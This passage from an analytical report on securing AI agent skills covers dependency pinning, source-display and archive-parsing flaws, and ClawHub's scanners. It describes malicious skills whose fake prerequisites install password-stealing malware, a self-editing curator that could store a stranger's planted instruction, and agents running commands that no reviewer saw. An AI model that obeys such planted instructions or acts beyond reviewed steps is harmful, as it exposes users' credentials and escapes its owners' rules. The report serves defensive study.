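Jia and colleagues also traced packages involved in known attacks. Of the 3,413 skills that reached axios, a library for web requests, 98% reached it only through other skills. Manual checks found instructions that installed axios without specifying a version, so an agent would install whatever release was available. These findings do not show that 3,413 skills delivered malicious code. Most axios releases are harmless, and an agent may never follow the link. The count also includes optional dependencies, and the skill format has no standard way to install one skill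 because another mentions it.

The program may also be less accurate on the full collection than on the test. The researchers chose the 500 test skills to represent every kind of dependency well, but the program found no dependencies in almost two-thirds of the full collection. When skills have fewer real dependencies, false matches make up a larger share of what the program reports. Even if the true figure were half as high, more than 250,000 public skills would depend on something outside their folders.

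### Agents that edit their own skills

In the cases so far, the late material came from a person. An agent can also write it. Xiong and Tan (2026), in *EASE*, describe a system that maintains a growing collection of skills as the agent works. It follows a loop:

1. The agent picks the few skills in its collection that seem most relevant to the new task.
2. It attempts the task, and the system records its actions and any feedback.
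3. A second model, the curator, reads this record and decides which skills to add, modify or delete.
4. The changed collection is available from the next task on.

If S_t is the collection of skills before task t and Δ_t is the set of edits made after that task, then S_{t+1} = Δ_t(S_t). The collection starts empty and the curator writes every skill in it, so a reviewer who approved S_1 has approved none of the skills in use after a hundred tasks. Two copies of the same agent will also end up with different skills if they do different work.

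These edits seem useful. In tests on simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, Xiong and Tan report better results than with other ways of storing skills and memories, and 9.1% to 14.5% fewer tokens at deployment. They also found that a curator worked best with the model it had trained alongside. Their system therefore adapts its edits to each model's habits, for example by adding explicit checks for a model that often attempts impossible actions. A central review that approved one text for all models would lose some of the gain.

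During training, another model judges the quality of the curator's skills. At deployment that model is no longer used, and the curator's edits take effect without anyone's approval. This hardly matters in a simulated shop, but an agent that reads email or public web pages could record a stranger's instruction as a useful procedure and follow it weeks later, after the original message was gone. EASE wasn't tested against such an attack, so how often its curator would make that mistake is unknown. Keeping skills fixed during a session would not be enough to prevent it, because the curator works between tasks.

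### What pinning and bundling would repair

Pinning the outside material by digest, or bundling it into the reviewed artifact, would repair most of these cases, at different costs:

| What arrives late | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries within a version range | Pin the whole tree by digest | Security fixes wait until someone updates the pins |
| A file that an install script downloads | Put its digest in the package | Each new file needs a new release of the package |
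| The script from polyfill.io | Serve one fixed copy | New browsers download code they don't need |
| Setup instructions on a web page | Copy them into the skill | The copy goes out of date |
| Another skill | Pin it to a commit, or copy it | More to review, and updates by hand |
| An online service | None, since its operator can change it at any time | Doing without the service |
| The agent's own edits | Freeze the skill and review each edit | The agent improves more slowly |

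Pinning libraries has modest drawbacks, and a published skill probably has no good reason to leave them unpinned. But someone who pins all 1,754 packages behind the Windows 95 skill has probably not read them, so closure holds only if the reviewer exempts them from review, as people exempt the operating system. For a skill that designs retro web pages, it may be better to use fewer packages.

Bundling a copy of the linked page with the skill would have stopped AIR's test. The link led to Google's real documentation when the scanners passed the skill, so a copy made then would have been harmless, and AIR could not have changed it later. But Stitch's setup steps were still changing, so the copy might have been wrong within weeks. A digest of the page would reveal changes, but many pages change daily for trivial reasons, such as a date in the footer, and people soon ignore alerts that are nearly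 always false. The best compromise is probably to link to a text file at a fixed commit and have the reviewer update the link to a newer commit after reading the differences.

SafeDep also recommends limiting the agent's network access to the addresses it needs. This would block a download from an unknown server, but not a malicious release on PyPI if the agent needs PyPI.

A skill registry could go further and copy Chrome's rule, requiring every skill to be complete when submitted. But code and data are harder to separate for an agent than for a browser. A browser executes scripts but only displays photographs, so Google can ban outside scripts and allow outside photographs. An agent reads both setup instructions and product reviews as text and may act on either, which makes it much like the interpreter that Chrome's policy forbids developers to build. Banning all outside text would rule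 out skills that search the web, answer email or read bug reports, which are among the most useful. A narrower rule could let skills fetch material to work on, but not instructions to follow. A reviewer could have rejected AIR's skill under that rule just by reading SKILL.md, but the rule would not guarantee that an agent ignores an instruction it finds in a product review.

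## When reviewer and machine read the same bytes differently

A reviewer may be wrong about what software will do even when the user has exactly the bytes the reviewer approved, an untampered build produced them, and nothing else is loaded at run time. In ordinary software, this can happen because the screen misrepresents the file, two programs unpack the same file differently, or the source code does not fully specify the machine's behaviour.

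### A misleading display

A text file stores characters as numbers, which the Unicode standard assigns. Because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, Unicode includes invisible control characters that change the order in which a screen displays text. Compilers ignore the display order and read the characters in the order they are stored. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson showed in 12 programming languages that an attacker can use these control characters to make the screen display a valid program that differs from the one the compiler translates. For example, a security check that appears to be active might be part of a comment.

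Most disguised changes are at least visible. In 2003 an attacker tried to insert a backdoor into the Linux kernel by changing `==` to `=`. The change was easy to miss, but it was visible on the screen, and experienced developers noticed it.

The same confusion can arise by accident. Leroy and Davis (2024), in *Unicode Source Code Handling*, describe a programmer who names a class in a mixture of English and Russian and types one letter with the wrong keyboard layout. The Latin O and the Cyrillic О look identical, but the compiler treats them as different characters. When the programmer later types the name correctly, the compiler reports that no such class exists, and the programmer cannot see the cause on the screen.

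Boucher and Anderson began warning software makers in July 2021, before publishing. Of the 19 organisations they contacted, nine committed to releasing a patch. The responses differed:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Stops with an error |
| GCC | Gives a warning by default |
| Clang, another C compiler | Has a check in a companion tool, to keep the compiler fast |
| Java | No change, because the team considered it a problem for code editors |
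| GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab | Make the control characters visible |
| Visual Studio Code, Emacs | Highlight suspicious characters |

The Java team had a point, since its compiler followed the language definition. But a check in the compiler protects more people, because all the code goes through a compiler, while reviewers read it in many different editors and websites.

Boucher and Anderson's simplest proposal was to ban the control characters from source code. Leroy and Davis advise against a ban because programmers who write in right-to-left scripts need these characters, and because ordinary Hebrew letters can reorder a line of code even without control characters. Their standard recommends that editors lay out code according to its structure, so that text in one part can't move into another. The standard came from a working group whose first results, according to the Unicode Consortium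 (2023), were changes to the core specifications in September 2022.

There was little sign of attacks at first. GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for the researchers and found 7,444 with suspicious control characters. Of these, 98.8% had an innocent cause, such as badly formed Hebrew text. The rest included a security tool's example and experiments by people who had received the confidential warning. By 2026 criminals were using a related method. Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* describes GlassWorm, a campaign in which they hid malicious programs in what looked like empty space. Investigators traced hundreds of compromised components to it.

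GitHub (2025) had added a warning about hidden text the previous May. That same month, the maintainer of the widely used data-transfer program curl wrote in *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) that the warning did not catch look-alike letters. GitHub told him it was working on a fix. Even a perfect warning on GitHub's website would help only people who view the file there.

### One archive, two sets of files

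Most packages are distributed as archives, so a scanner and an installer each have to unpack the same file. In August 2025, the makers of uv, the Python tool that fetched parse-lib for the formatter skill, disclosed that uv could unpack some archives differently from other tools.

Python's ready-to-install packages, called wheels, are ZIP archives. A ZIP file describes its contents twice, in a header before each file and in a directory at the end, and the two normally agree. The installer uv relied on the headers, which let it start unpacking during the download, while most other Python tools relied on the directory. If the two disagreed, uv could install files that a scanner had not checked. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) traces the problem to the ZIP format's design in 1989, when a large archive might fill several disks and rewriting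 it was slow.

The archive's digest would be the same for both tools, so a lockfile would not reveal the difference. Astral's *uv security advisory* notes that this undermines the assumption that someone who trusts an archive's digest can trust the files inside it. This could fairly be called a failure of the same-bytes condition too, since the colleague examined one set of unpacked files and the user runs another. Both sets come from the same archive, but its digest doesn't determine what a given tool will extract.

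Go's package system computes a digest from the unpacked files and their names instead. Larson (2025), in *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits*, likes this approach because it ignores irrelevant details such as timestamps, but warns that it doesn't account for archives that different tools unpack differently. This approach would catch the difference if the installer hashed the files it had just written and compared the result with the reviewer's digest. But if a separate tool unpacked the archive again to compute the digest, that tool might get the harmless files.

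Since version 0.8.6, uv has refused archives whose two descriptions conflict, and PyPI now rejects them at upload. Neither PyPI nor Astral found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw through PyPI. The new checks disrupt very little. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, 13,468 publish wheels, and PyPI found faults in only eight of those. Other registries may lack these checks, so Astral advises their users to examine the archives.

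Python already had a partial safeguard. Each wheel contains a file called RECORD, which lists the other files and usually their digests. The packaging rules require installers to reject a wheel whose contents don't match its RECORD, but Larson reports that no popular installer did so. PyPI announced that from 1 February 2026 it would reject newly uploaded wheels with a mismatch.

The problem extends well beyond Python. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 programs and libraries that read ZIP files and found that almost all of the 1,225 pairs disagreed about some archive. The format's specification is imprecise, so in some disagreements neither program is clearly wrong. According to Larson, the program with the fewest disagreements has so few because it rejects many unusual archives. That seems the right choice for an installer, because an honest publisher can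 rebuild a rejected package.

A similar flaw affected uv's handling of tar, another archive format, up to version 0.9.4. OSV's *uv has differential in tar extraction with PAX headers* rates the impact as low because Python packages in tar form can already run any code during installation. That is a good argument for users who install packages without review, but it is weaker for those who rely on a review, because the reviewer could have found malicious installation code if the archive had unpacked the same way for the reviewer and the user.

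### Source that leaves the behaviour open

A reviewer can also see the right source, understand the language well and still expect something the compiled program won't do. *WYSINWYX* (Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues, 2005) named this problem "What You See Is Not What You eXecute". The processor runs machine code, and the compiler that produces it makes many choices the source doesn't specify.

GrammaTech, a software-analysis company where three of the four researchers worked, gives the example of a C program that handles a password. In simplified form:

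```
read_password(password);
log_in(password);
memset(password, 0, sizeof(password));
```

The last line overwrites the password with zeros so that it doesn't stay in memory, where another program might find it. But because the program never reads the password again, the compiler may remove that line as useless. The C standard permits this because erasing unused memory isn't part of the program's observable behaviour. If the compiler does remove the line, the password stays in memory when the program runs, even though the reviewer saw code that erases it.

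Compilers can remove safety checks in the same way. Suppose that `size` is a signed integer, meaning one that can be negative, and a program contains this line:

```
if (size + 100 < size) reject();
```

On most processors, a signed integer that grows too large wraps round to a negative value, so the line looks like a test for overflow. But C leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens and delete the test. A different compiler, or the same one with other settings, may keep it.

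Both results are faithful translations, so the derivation condition holds. A second party who rebuilt the program with the same compiler and settings would get identical bytes, with the same check missing. Because the translations are faithful, no single patch could fix the problem, but programmers have gained ways to state what they want. The C standard published in 2024 includes a version of `memset` intended for erasing secrets, which compilers should not remove, and GCC has a setting that makes overflow wrap around.

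A reviewer can instead analyse the binary. *What you see is not what you eXecute*, by Balakrishnan and Reps, describes seven years of work on recovering approximate information about a program's variables from machine code alone, and on tracking how values move between them. GrammaTech has a commercial interest in such analysis, but anyone with a disassembler can check the paper's password example. The analysis applies only to the binary examined, so it may have to be repeated when the compiler version changes.

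### Inputs, dates and settings

Even if the colleague had the right machine code and understood it completely, they would not know everything the formatter will do. Its behavior also depends on its input, its settings, the files around it and the clock, and the colleague hasn't seen next month's files or the user's laptop.

For example, if format.py doesn't specify a text encoding, older versions of Python use the computer's default. The same script may then work on the colleague's Linux machine but corrupt accented letters on a Windows laptop with a different default.

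On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players froze. Their clock software converted a count of days into a year by repeatedly subtracting the length of a year. On the 366th day of a leap year, the loop ran forever without subtracting anything. The players had been on sale since late 2006, and 2008 was their first leap year, so two years of ordinary use had not revealed the fault. A reviewer could have found it in the source, but probably only by tracing the code for that day.

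Attackers can deliberately make a program's behaviour depend on such conditions. Stuxnet sabotaged only industrial controllers connected to a particular arrangement of equipment, so running it on an office laptop would not have shown the sabotage. Reading the code could reveal the condition, but not which customers' machines would meet it.

Even small programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. A 1,000-byte file can have 256^1000 different contents, or about 10^2408. Reviewers therefore have to reason about whole classes of inputs, for instance by showing that no input can make the formatter open a network connection.

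### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1953 paper that no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether that program can upload the user's file.

Rice's theorem states that, for every non-trivial semantic property of programs, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on the function φ_p that a program p computes, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. The function φ_p gives p's result for each input on which p finishes and is undefined for the rest. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

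To apply this to uploading, count whatever a program has sent by the time it finishes as part of its result. The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program p and input x, whether p eventually finishes on x. Suppose that someone did have a perfect upload checker. Take a formatter g that uploads files, and for any p and x write a new program q:

```
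def q(y):
    p(x)          # run p in isolation and discard its result
    return g(y)
```

If p finishes on x, q then does exactly what g does, so it uploads files. If p runs forever, q never reaches g and uploads nothing. We could therefore use the checker's result on q to determine whether p finishes on x. Turing showed that no algorithm can always decide this, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works for any non-trivial property that a program which never finishes lacks. If such a program has the property, the argument applies to the property's negation.

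Analysing programs can still be useful despite this theorem. The theorem does not cover properties of the text, such as whether format.py imports a networking library, which a simple search can settle. People can also prove things about a particular program. In 2009 a research team published a proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including building the tools, and the original proof assumed that the compiler was correct.

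Automatic analysis is also possible if the tool is allowed to return "don't know" or reject some good programs. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, but first a verifier has to establish that each one will finish and will access only permitted memory. It rejects anything it can't verify, including some safe programs, which developers then have to rewrite. Other scanners are designed to raise fewer false alarms, but miss some malicious programs as a result.

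The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it finished or returned to an earlier state. But one gigabyte of memory alone has about 2^(8.6 billion) possible states, so this method is impractical.

### What a language definition contributes

Reviewers of ordinary code can consult a published definition of the language. Boucher and Anderson note that compilers aim to implement such specifications and that developers treat deviations as bugs. If the colleague expects one result and the machine produces another, the definition usually shows which is wrong. Suppose the formatter contains the call `f(a(), b())`. Java's definition requires `a` to run before `b`, while C's allows either order. C's definition still helps, because a careful reviewer knows from it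 not to approve code that depends on one order.

The interpreter also mostly gives the same result for the same input and state. One exception is that Python, by default, varies the order of strings in a set between runs, so a formatter that collected import lines in a set might arrange them differently each time. But programmers can read in Python's documentation that they shouldn't rely on that order, and the formatter's author can sort the lines. Random numbers and programs that do several things at once cause similar variation, usually from places in the source that a reviewer can identify.

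This consistency makes tests worth running. If the formatter works on an awkward file for the colleague, it should work on that file for the user too, provided the versions and settings match. If it ruins a file for the user, the user can send the colleague that file and the settings, and the colleague can usually reproduce the fault, find the line responsible and check that a correction works.

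## What registry review of skills finds and misses

Pinning a skill does little good unless someone has examined the pinned version, and for most public skills there is no sign that anyone has. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular early that year. For most of its skills, users can rely only on the registry's automated review.

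### How ClawHub reviews a skill

ClawHub started with almost no checks. In February 2026, The Hacker News reported that anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had by then let users report skills, and ClawHub hid any skill with more than three reports. By June the registry was reviewing every new version before publication. OpenClaw describes the steps:

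1. Three scanners examine the skill: VirusTotal, ClawHub's own static analysis, and SkillSpector, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA.
2. ClawScan, a language model acting as a judge, reads the three results along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. It returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.
3. ClawHub adds a Skill Card, which tells users who published the skill, what it can do and what ClawScan found.

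| Instrument | What it examines | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | Known malware | New code, and instructions that give an agent too much authority |
| Static analysis | Text and code, using fixed patterns | Dangerous commands, exposed passwords, untrusted download sources | Why a command is there, and whether anything ever runs it |
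| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, using fixed checks and a language model | Hidden instructions, excessive permissions, behaviour that doesn't fit the description | What the skill does when it runs |
| ClawScan | The three results and the context | Skills that look malicious on balance | Anything that wasn't in the artifact at publication |

For the formatter skill, VirusTotal would flag format.py if it contained known malware, and static analysis would flag a line that runs a shell command. SkillSpector might warn that a tool for tidying files can also use the network. ClawScan would then have to assess whether any of these findings mattered.

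A suspicious verdict means users should look more closely before trusting the skill. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and don't block a skill by themselves. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) lists signing as a proposed further step, so at that time no signature tied a verdict to the files a user downloaded. ClawHub does supply SHA-256 digests of its files, and Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) used these to check their own copies in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They also describe a changed set of scanners that includes Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard alongside SkillSpector and the static analysis.

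### How little the scanners overlap

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, collected the results for the latest versions of 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026. They had expected the three scanners to flag mostly the same skills. To measure the overlap between two scanners, they divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged:

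```
J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

The result was at most 10.4% for any pair of scanners. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

These overlaps are less dramatic than they look, because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, while VirusTotal flagged 5,225 and static analysis flagged 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, their overlap would have been only 4,434 / 32,856, or 13.5%. The last column below gives this maximum for each pair.

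| Pair | Skills both flagged | Overlap | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% |

SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, which is more than chance would produce, but not hugely more, since SkillSpector flags nearly half of all skills. Its high flag rate also explains the 81.9%, since SkillSpector alone accounts for 91% of the skills with a single flag. VirusTotal and static analysis provide the best evidence of a real difference between scanners. They flag similar numbers of skills, so they could have overlapped almost completely, but they rarely flagged the same ones.

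### Different questions or plain mistakes

OpenClaw thinks the scanners disagree because each looks for a different kind of risk, not because any of them is faulty. ClawScan's verdicts fit that view. The table shows how often each scanner had flagged the skills given each verdict.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
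| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious group, and SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious group. Scanners can reasonably disagree about the same skill. For example, one skill uses the existing login from a user's desktop app to copy the user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it the highest risk score, 100, while ClawScan rated it clean. Both results make sense because the skill handles private data and openly discloses that it does.

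But the verdicts can't establish which scanner was right. ClawScan reads the scanners' results before giving a verdict, and both it and SkillSpector use language models, which may make the same mistakes. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they measured agreement, not correctness. OpenClaw has since released ClawScan as a public tool, and its page on pkg.go.dev cites the study as having found that several scanners with a judge work better than any single one, which may well be true but isn't something the study tested.

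To test the scanners against human judgment, Xiong and Zhang had two annotators decide whether each of 180 ClawHub skills gave enough cause for concern to need human review. The annotators worked without seeing the scanners' output, then discussed the cases on which they differed. A scanner based on a language model had flagged 61% of the skills that needed review, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, about 24% needed review. These estimates apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, and may not hold for the whole registry.

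VirusTotal scored low partly because it was built to recognise malware, while the annotators had a much broader concern. Yang and colleagues tested the detectors on the narrower question of whether a skill is malicious, using 886 malicious skills (243 found in public registries and the rest built by researchers) and 591 benign ones. ClawHub's static analysis labelled only 7.4% of the malicious skills as malicious, and none of the benign ones. SkillSpector caught between 69% and 94% of the malicious skills, depending on which language model it used, and wrongly rejected between 7% and 22% of the benign ones.

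SkillSpector missed 454 cases across the three models, many of them through plain mistakes. In 203 cases it found the harmful behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill, and in another 109 its own second review discarded the finding. False alarms often occurred because detectors didn't consider what a skill was for. One detector rejected a skill that makes phone calls because the skill sent a secret key over the network, but the key was going to the service that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works.

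### ClawHavoc and the counts of malicious skills

The first large count of malicious skills came from Koi Security in February 2026. According to The Hacker News, it audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a campaign it named ClawHavoc. These skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or YouTube video summarisers. Their documentation looked professional and listed another program to install first under "Prerequisites". On Macs that program was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency and that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

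In ClawHavoc the malware was on another server, so a scan of the skill's files for known malware could easily find nothing. This is a familiar way to break the closure condition. But the instruction to install an unknown program was in plain view, so a careful reader could have rejected the skill. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, treats the campaign as a new class of threat because the attack was written in ordinary language. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3% of which used a fake prerequisite, and concludes that most are ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. The second description fits ClawHavoc better, because people have been tricked into installing malware for decades and the program installed here was a standard Mac one.

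Later counts of ClawHavoc are hard to reconcile. *ASTELD* gives 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 and credits the security company Bitdefender, while Koc and colleagues present 824 as an update to Koi's count. *SKILLLITE* (2026) puts "over 800" at roughly 20% of the registry, and *SkillGate* (2026) gives the same percentage for a later total of 1,184. Neither fits the figures in *ASTELD*, by which 824 skills would be under 8% of the registry.

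Other researchers have searched more widely. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious by observing their behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, searched a random 10% sample of the skills on SkillsMP for leaks of passwords and keys, and found 83 malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports 627 malicious skills on ClawHub. A program picked out 2,473 candidates, and researchers then checked them by running them and reviewing them manually.

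| Count | Source of the skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | ClawHub, reported February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Public registries | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, 12 February 2026 | 83 of 17,022 | 0.49% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | ClawHub, 20 April 2026 | 627 of 66,157 | 0.95% |
| ClawScan | ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | 206 of 67,453 | 0.31% |

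The highest share is about 75 times the lowest, but that doesn't mean ClawHub was 75 times as dangerous as other registries or that it became safe by May. ClawHub grew from a few thousand skills to more than 65,000 within months. If all of Koi's 341 had stayed and nobody had added another, growth alone would have cut their share from 11.9% to 0.5%.

The studies also differ in what they count as malicious. ClawScan gave that verdict to a skill that openly offers to get past websites' bot checks, which might harm the websites but not necessarily the person who installs it. A count limited to theft from users would exclude it. Yang and colleagues re-examined Liu's 157 confirmed cases by hand and agreed that 95 were malicious, but considered 34 benign and placed the other 28 in between.

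Copies also inflate some totals. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench* and were left with 193. Two publishers posted 552 of the 627 skills in *From Instructions to Exploits*, and without them the share would be 0.11%. One of the two had 354 skills, the same number that *ASTELD* attributes to that account in ClawHavoc. Either ClawHub left those skills up for more than two months after the campaign became public, or the April snapshot included skills that ClawHub had already removed. By 15 July, all skills from both accounts were gone, and only 23 of the 627 could still be identified in the registry.

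These shares don't measure the chance that a user's next installation will be malicious, because people don't pick skills at random. Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads. One malicious skill in that group could do more damage than hundreds that nobody installs.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

*Trust No Skill*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a different kind of check, which it calls behavioural integrity verification. The check starts by comparing what a skill declares with what its code and instructions would do, rather than by looking for malice. It uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading a file or sending data over the network.

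A skill passes if it declares every capability that the analysis finds. Suppose the formatter skill's description mentions reading and writing files, but format.py also contacts the author's server. Sending data is then a mismatch, because the skill does it without declaring it. The script might be checking for a new version or stealing code, so a second stage estimates the likely intent. Fixed rules settle about two-thirds of cases, and a language model handles the rest by looking at all of a skill's mismatches together.

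In early 2026, Unit 42 checked all 49,943 skills in OpenClaw's registry for mismatches between what they declare and what they do. It found 250,706 mismatches, and 80.0% of the skills had at least one. Some are capabilities that a skill declares but never uses, which are almost always harmless leftovers from a template. Unit 42 classified 163,754 of the mismatches by intent, and attributed 81.1% of those to developers' oversights and 18.9% to hostile intent.

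Some capabilities are worrying only in combination. Reading a file is normal, and so is sending data, but a skill that reads a password file, encodes it and sends it out is probably stealing. Unit 42 found chains of this kind in 2,490 skills, or 5.0%, and recommends that a security team review all of them. In 88% of the chains, the skill either reads a secret and transmits it, or tries to override the agent's existing instructions and then send data out.

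The 2,490 skills are unconfirmed candidates for review, because a classifier assigned their intent and nobody ran them. ClawScan labelled only 206 skills malicious in a larger snapshot a few months later, so Unit 42's classifier probably flags too many skills, or ClawScan flags too few, or both. Yang and colleagues found that mismatches between description and behaviour were a common cause of false alarms, because honest developers often describe their skills badly. Unit 42 also concedes that an attacker who knew the method could write a description to mislead its language model. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if people think skills need more checking.

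Comparing what a skill declares with what it does is still useful, because a reviewer can check each mismatch against a particular line of the skill. It also gives honest authors a clear way to pass, by declaring everything the skill does. But an accurately declared skill can still do something a particular company doesn't allow.

### Harmless and permitted

Suppose the formatter's SKILL.md has the agent install a helper program by downloading and immediately running a script from the maker's website. The maker is a real company, the script works as described, and ClawScan correctly returns a clean verdict. A two-person startup may be happy with that, but a bank may forbid its agents to run any script that its security team hasn't approved, whoever wrote it.

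Whether a skill is malicious depends mainly on the skill, but whether an action is permitted also depends on whose machine it is, what data is on it and what rules its owner has set. A registry doesn't have this information when it publishes a skill, and none of its three verdicts can mark a skill as acceptable at a startup but forbidden at a bank. ClawScan called the skill that gets past checks for automated visitors malicious, but a company might still allow its own testers to use it on the company's own website.

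Taneja and Weber searched the public version of OpenClaw's data, which covers 66,192 skills. All three scanners and ClawScan rated 29,257 of them clean. Among those, they found 705 skills, from 135 publishers, whose instructions include an action that many organisations forbid an agent to take unattended. In 658 of them, the action was downloading and running code. The others involved reading stored credentials, running destructive commands, merging changes into protected code or starting an automated workflow.

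One publisher, Oomol, accounts for 506 of the 705 skills because it repeats the same installation command across its catalogue. The other 199 skills come from 134 publishers. The total shows how many skills could lead an agent to such an action, but the number of publishers is a better guide to how common the practice is.

Taneja and Weber checked 100 of the 705 by hand and judged that 92 contained the action, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84.8% to 96.5%). In most of the eight errors, the skill downloaded data and passed it to a program that only formatted it for display. None of the errors they describe resembles Oomol's installation command. About 28 of the 100 likely came from publishers other than Oomol. If all eight errors were among those, precision outside Oomol would be about 70%, and only about 140 of the 199 would contain the action.

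One person checked the detector, which the researchers had built themselves. They don't know how many such skills it missed. It reads only the code blocks in a skill's documentation, so the true number of such skills could be much higher. The researchers also didn't survey any organisations, and their evidence that many forbid these actions comes from two widely used sets of security rules. One, from the Center for Internet Security, calls for blocking unauthorised scripts. The other, from the US standards agency NIST, calls for policies on what users may install, and gives software of unknown or suspect origin as an example of what to prohibit. Both are reasonable grounds, but how an auditor would apply them to an agent's commands isn't settled.

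Both researchers work for Pheo, which sells a product that checks an agent's actions against an organisation's rules. They used that product to find the 705 skills, and outsiders can run it but can't read its code. A finding that registries don't do this checking helps Pheo sell the product. The researchers disclose this interest and publish the script that reproduces the count.

The distinction holds even if the exact number is wrong. No sign of malicious intent was found in the 92 correct cases. Instructions to download and run code were also slightly more common among the skills that every instrument rated clean (2.25%) than among all 66,192 (1.73%). If these instructions were mainly a sign of malice that the scanners sometimes missed, they should have been rarer in the clean group.

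The first premise behind Monday's approval is that the reviewed artifact is acceptable, but ClawHub and the bank judge this by different standards. ClawHub's standard is roughly "not malicious", while the bank also requires that the artifact break none of its rules. An artifact can therefore correctly receive a clean verdict, and meet every other condition, but still be unacceptable to the bank. Ordinary packages have the same problem, since the installation instructions for many respectable libraries include a command the bank would refuse to run.

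The bank can review the skill again against its own rules, and might then reject it or replace the download command with an approved copy of the helper program. OpenClaw's public version of ClawScan lets users configure the judge, so the bank could automate part of this work. But the review would still cover only the skill's files, and Taneja and Weber also recorded agents running commands that appear nowhere in the documentation they were following.

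## What an agent runs when it follows a reviewed skill

The formatter skill contains one command, which runs scripts/format.py on the files the user names. An agent following the skill will probably run other commands too. It may check which version of Python is installed, list the folder to find the files, and compare the result with the original. The model writes these commands while it works, so no reviewer or scanner could have read them beforehand. Taneja and Weber measured how often this happens.

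### 144 commands from 39 skills

Taneja and Weber picked 40 skills that ClawScan and all three scanners had rated clean, with no more than one from any publisher. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 followed each skill in its own disposable container, with no passwords and no access to the researchers' files. A filter decided which commands could run, and the agent received a refusal for the others. The output from one skill crashed the recording program, leaving 39 skills and 144 commands.

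For each command, the researchers checked whether its exact text appeared in SKILL.md. If not, they checked whether any code block in SKILL.md contained a command of the same kind. They used a list of 33 kinds, such as running code from the internet, reading credentials, destroying data and editing documentation. Pheo's product, which contains no language model at this step, assigns the kind by comparing the text of a command c with a pattern for each one:

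```
kind(c) = the most severe kind whose pattern c matches
          shell_exec, if c matches no pattern
```

The last kind, shell_exec, covers every command that the product doesn't classify more specifically. The researchers ran the same classifier over the code blocks in each SKILL.md.

They had done the study once before but hadn't kept the program that ran it. The two runs gave similar results:

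| Command | This run | Earlier run |
|---|---|---|
| Copied exactly from SKILL.md | 2 (1.4%) | 3 (3.2%) |
| New, but of a kind found in a code block | 92 (63.9%) | 56 (60.2%) |
| Of a kind found in no code block | 50 (34.7%) | 34 (36.6%) |
| Total | 144, from 39 skills | 93, from 40 skills |

Agents added options, redirected output and split one step into several. When a skill documented `go install`, for example, the agent first checked that Go was installed. When a one-line installer failed, the agent downloaded the script to a file and read it.

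A check that only allowed commands written in the skill would have blocked the 98.6% that weren't exact copies. But reviewers don't expect an agent to copy commands letter for letter, and someone who has approved `go install` is unlikely to object to a version check before it. Taneja and Weber rightly put more weight on the 34.7%. A careful reviewer might list the kinds of things a skill makes an agent do, and a list made from the code blocks would have missed that share of the commands.

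### How surprising the 50 commands were

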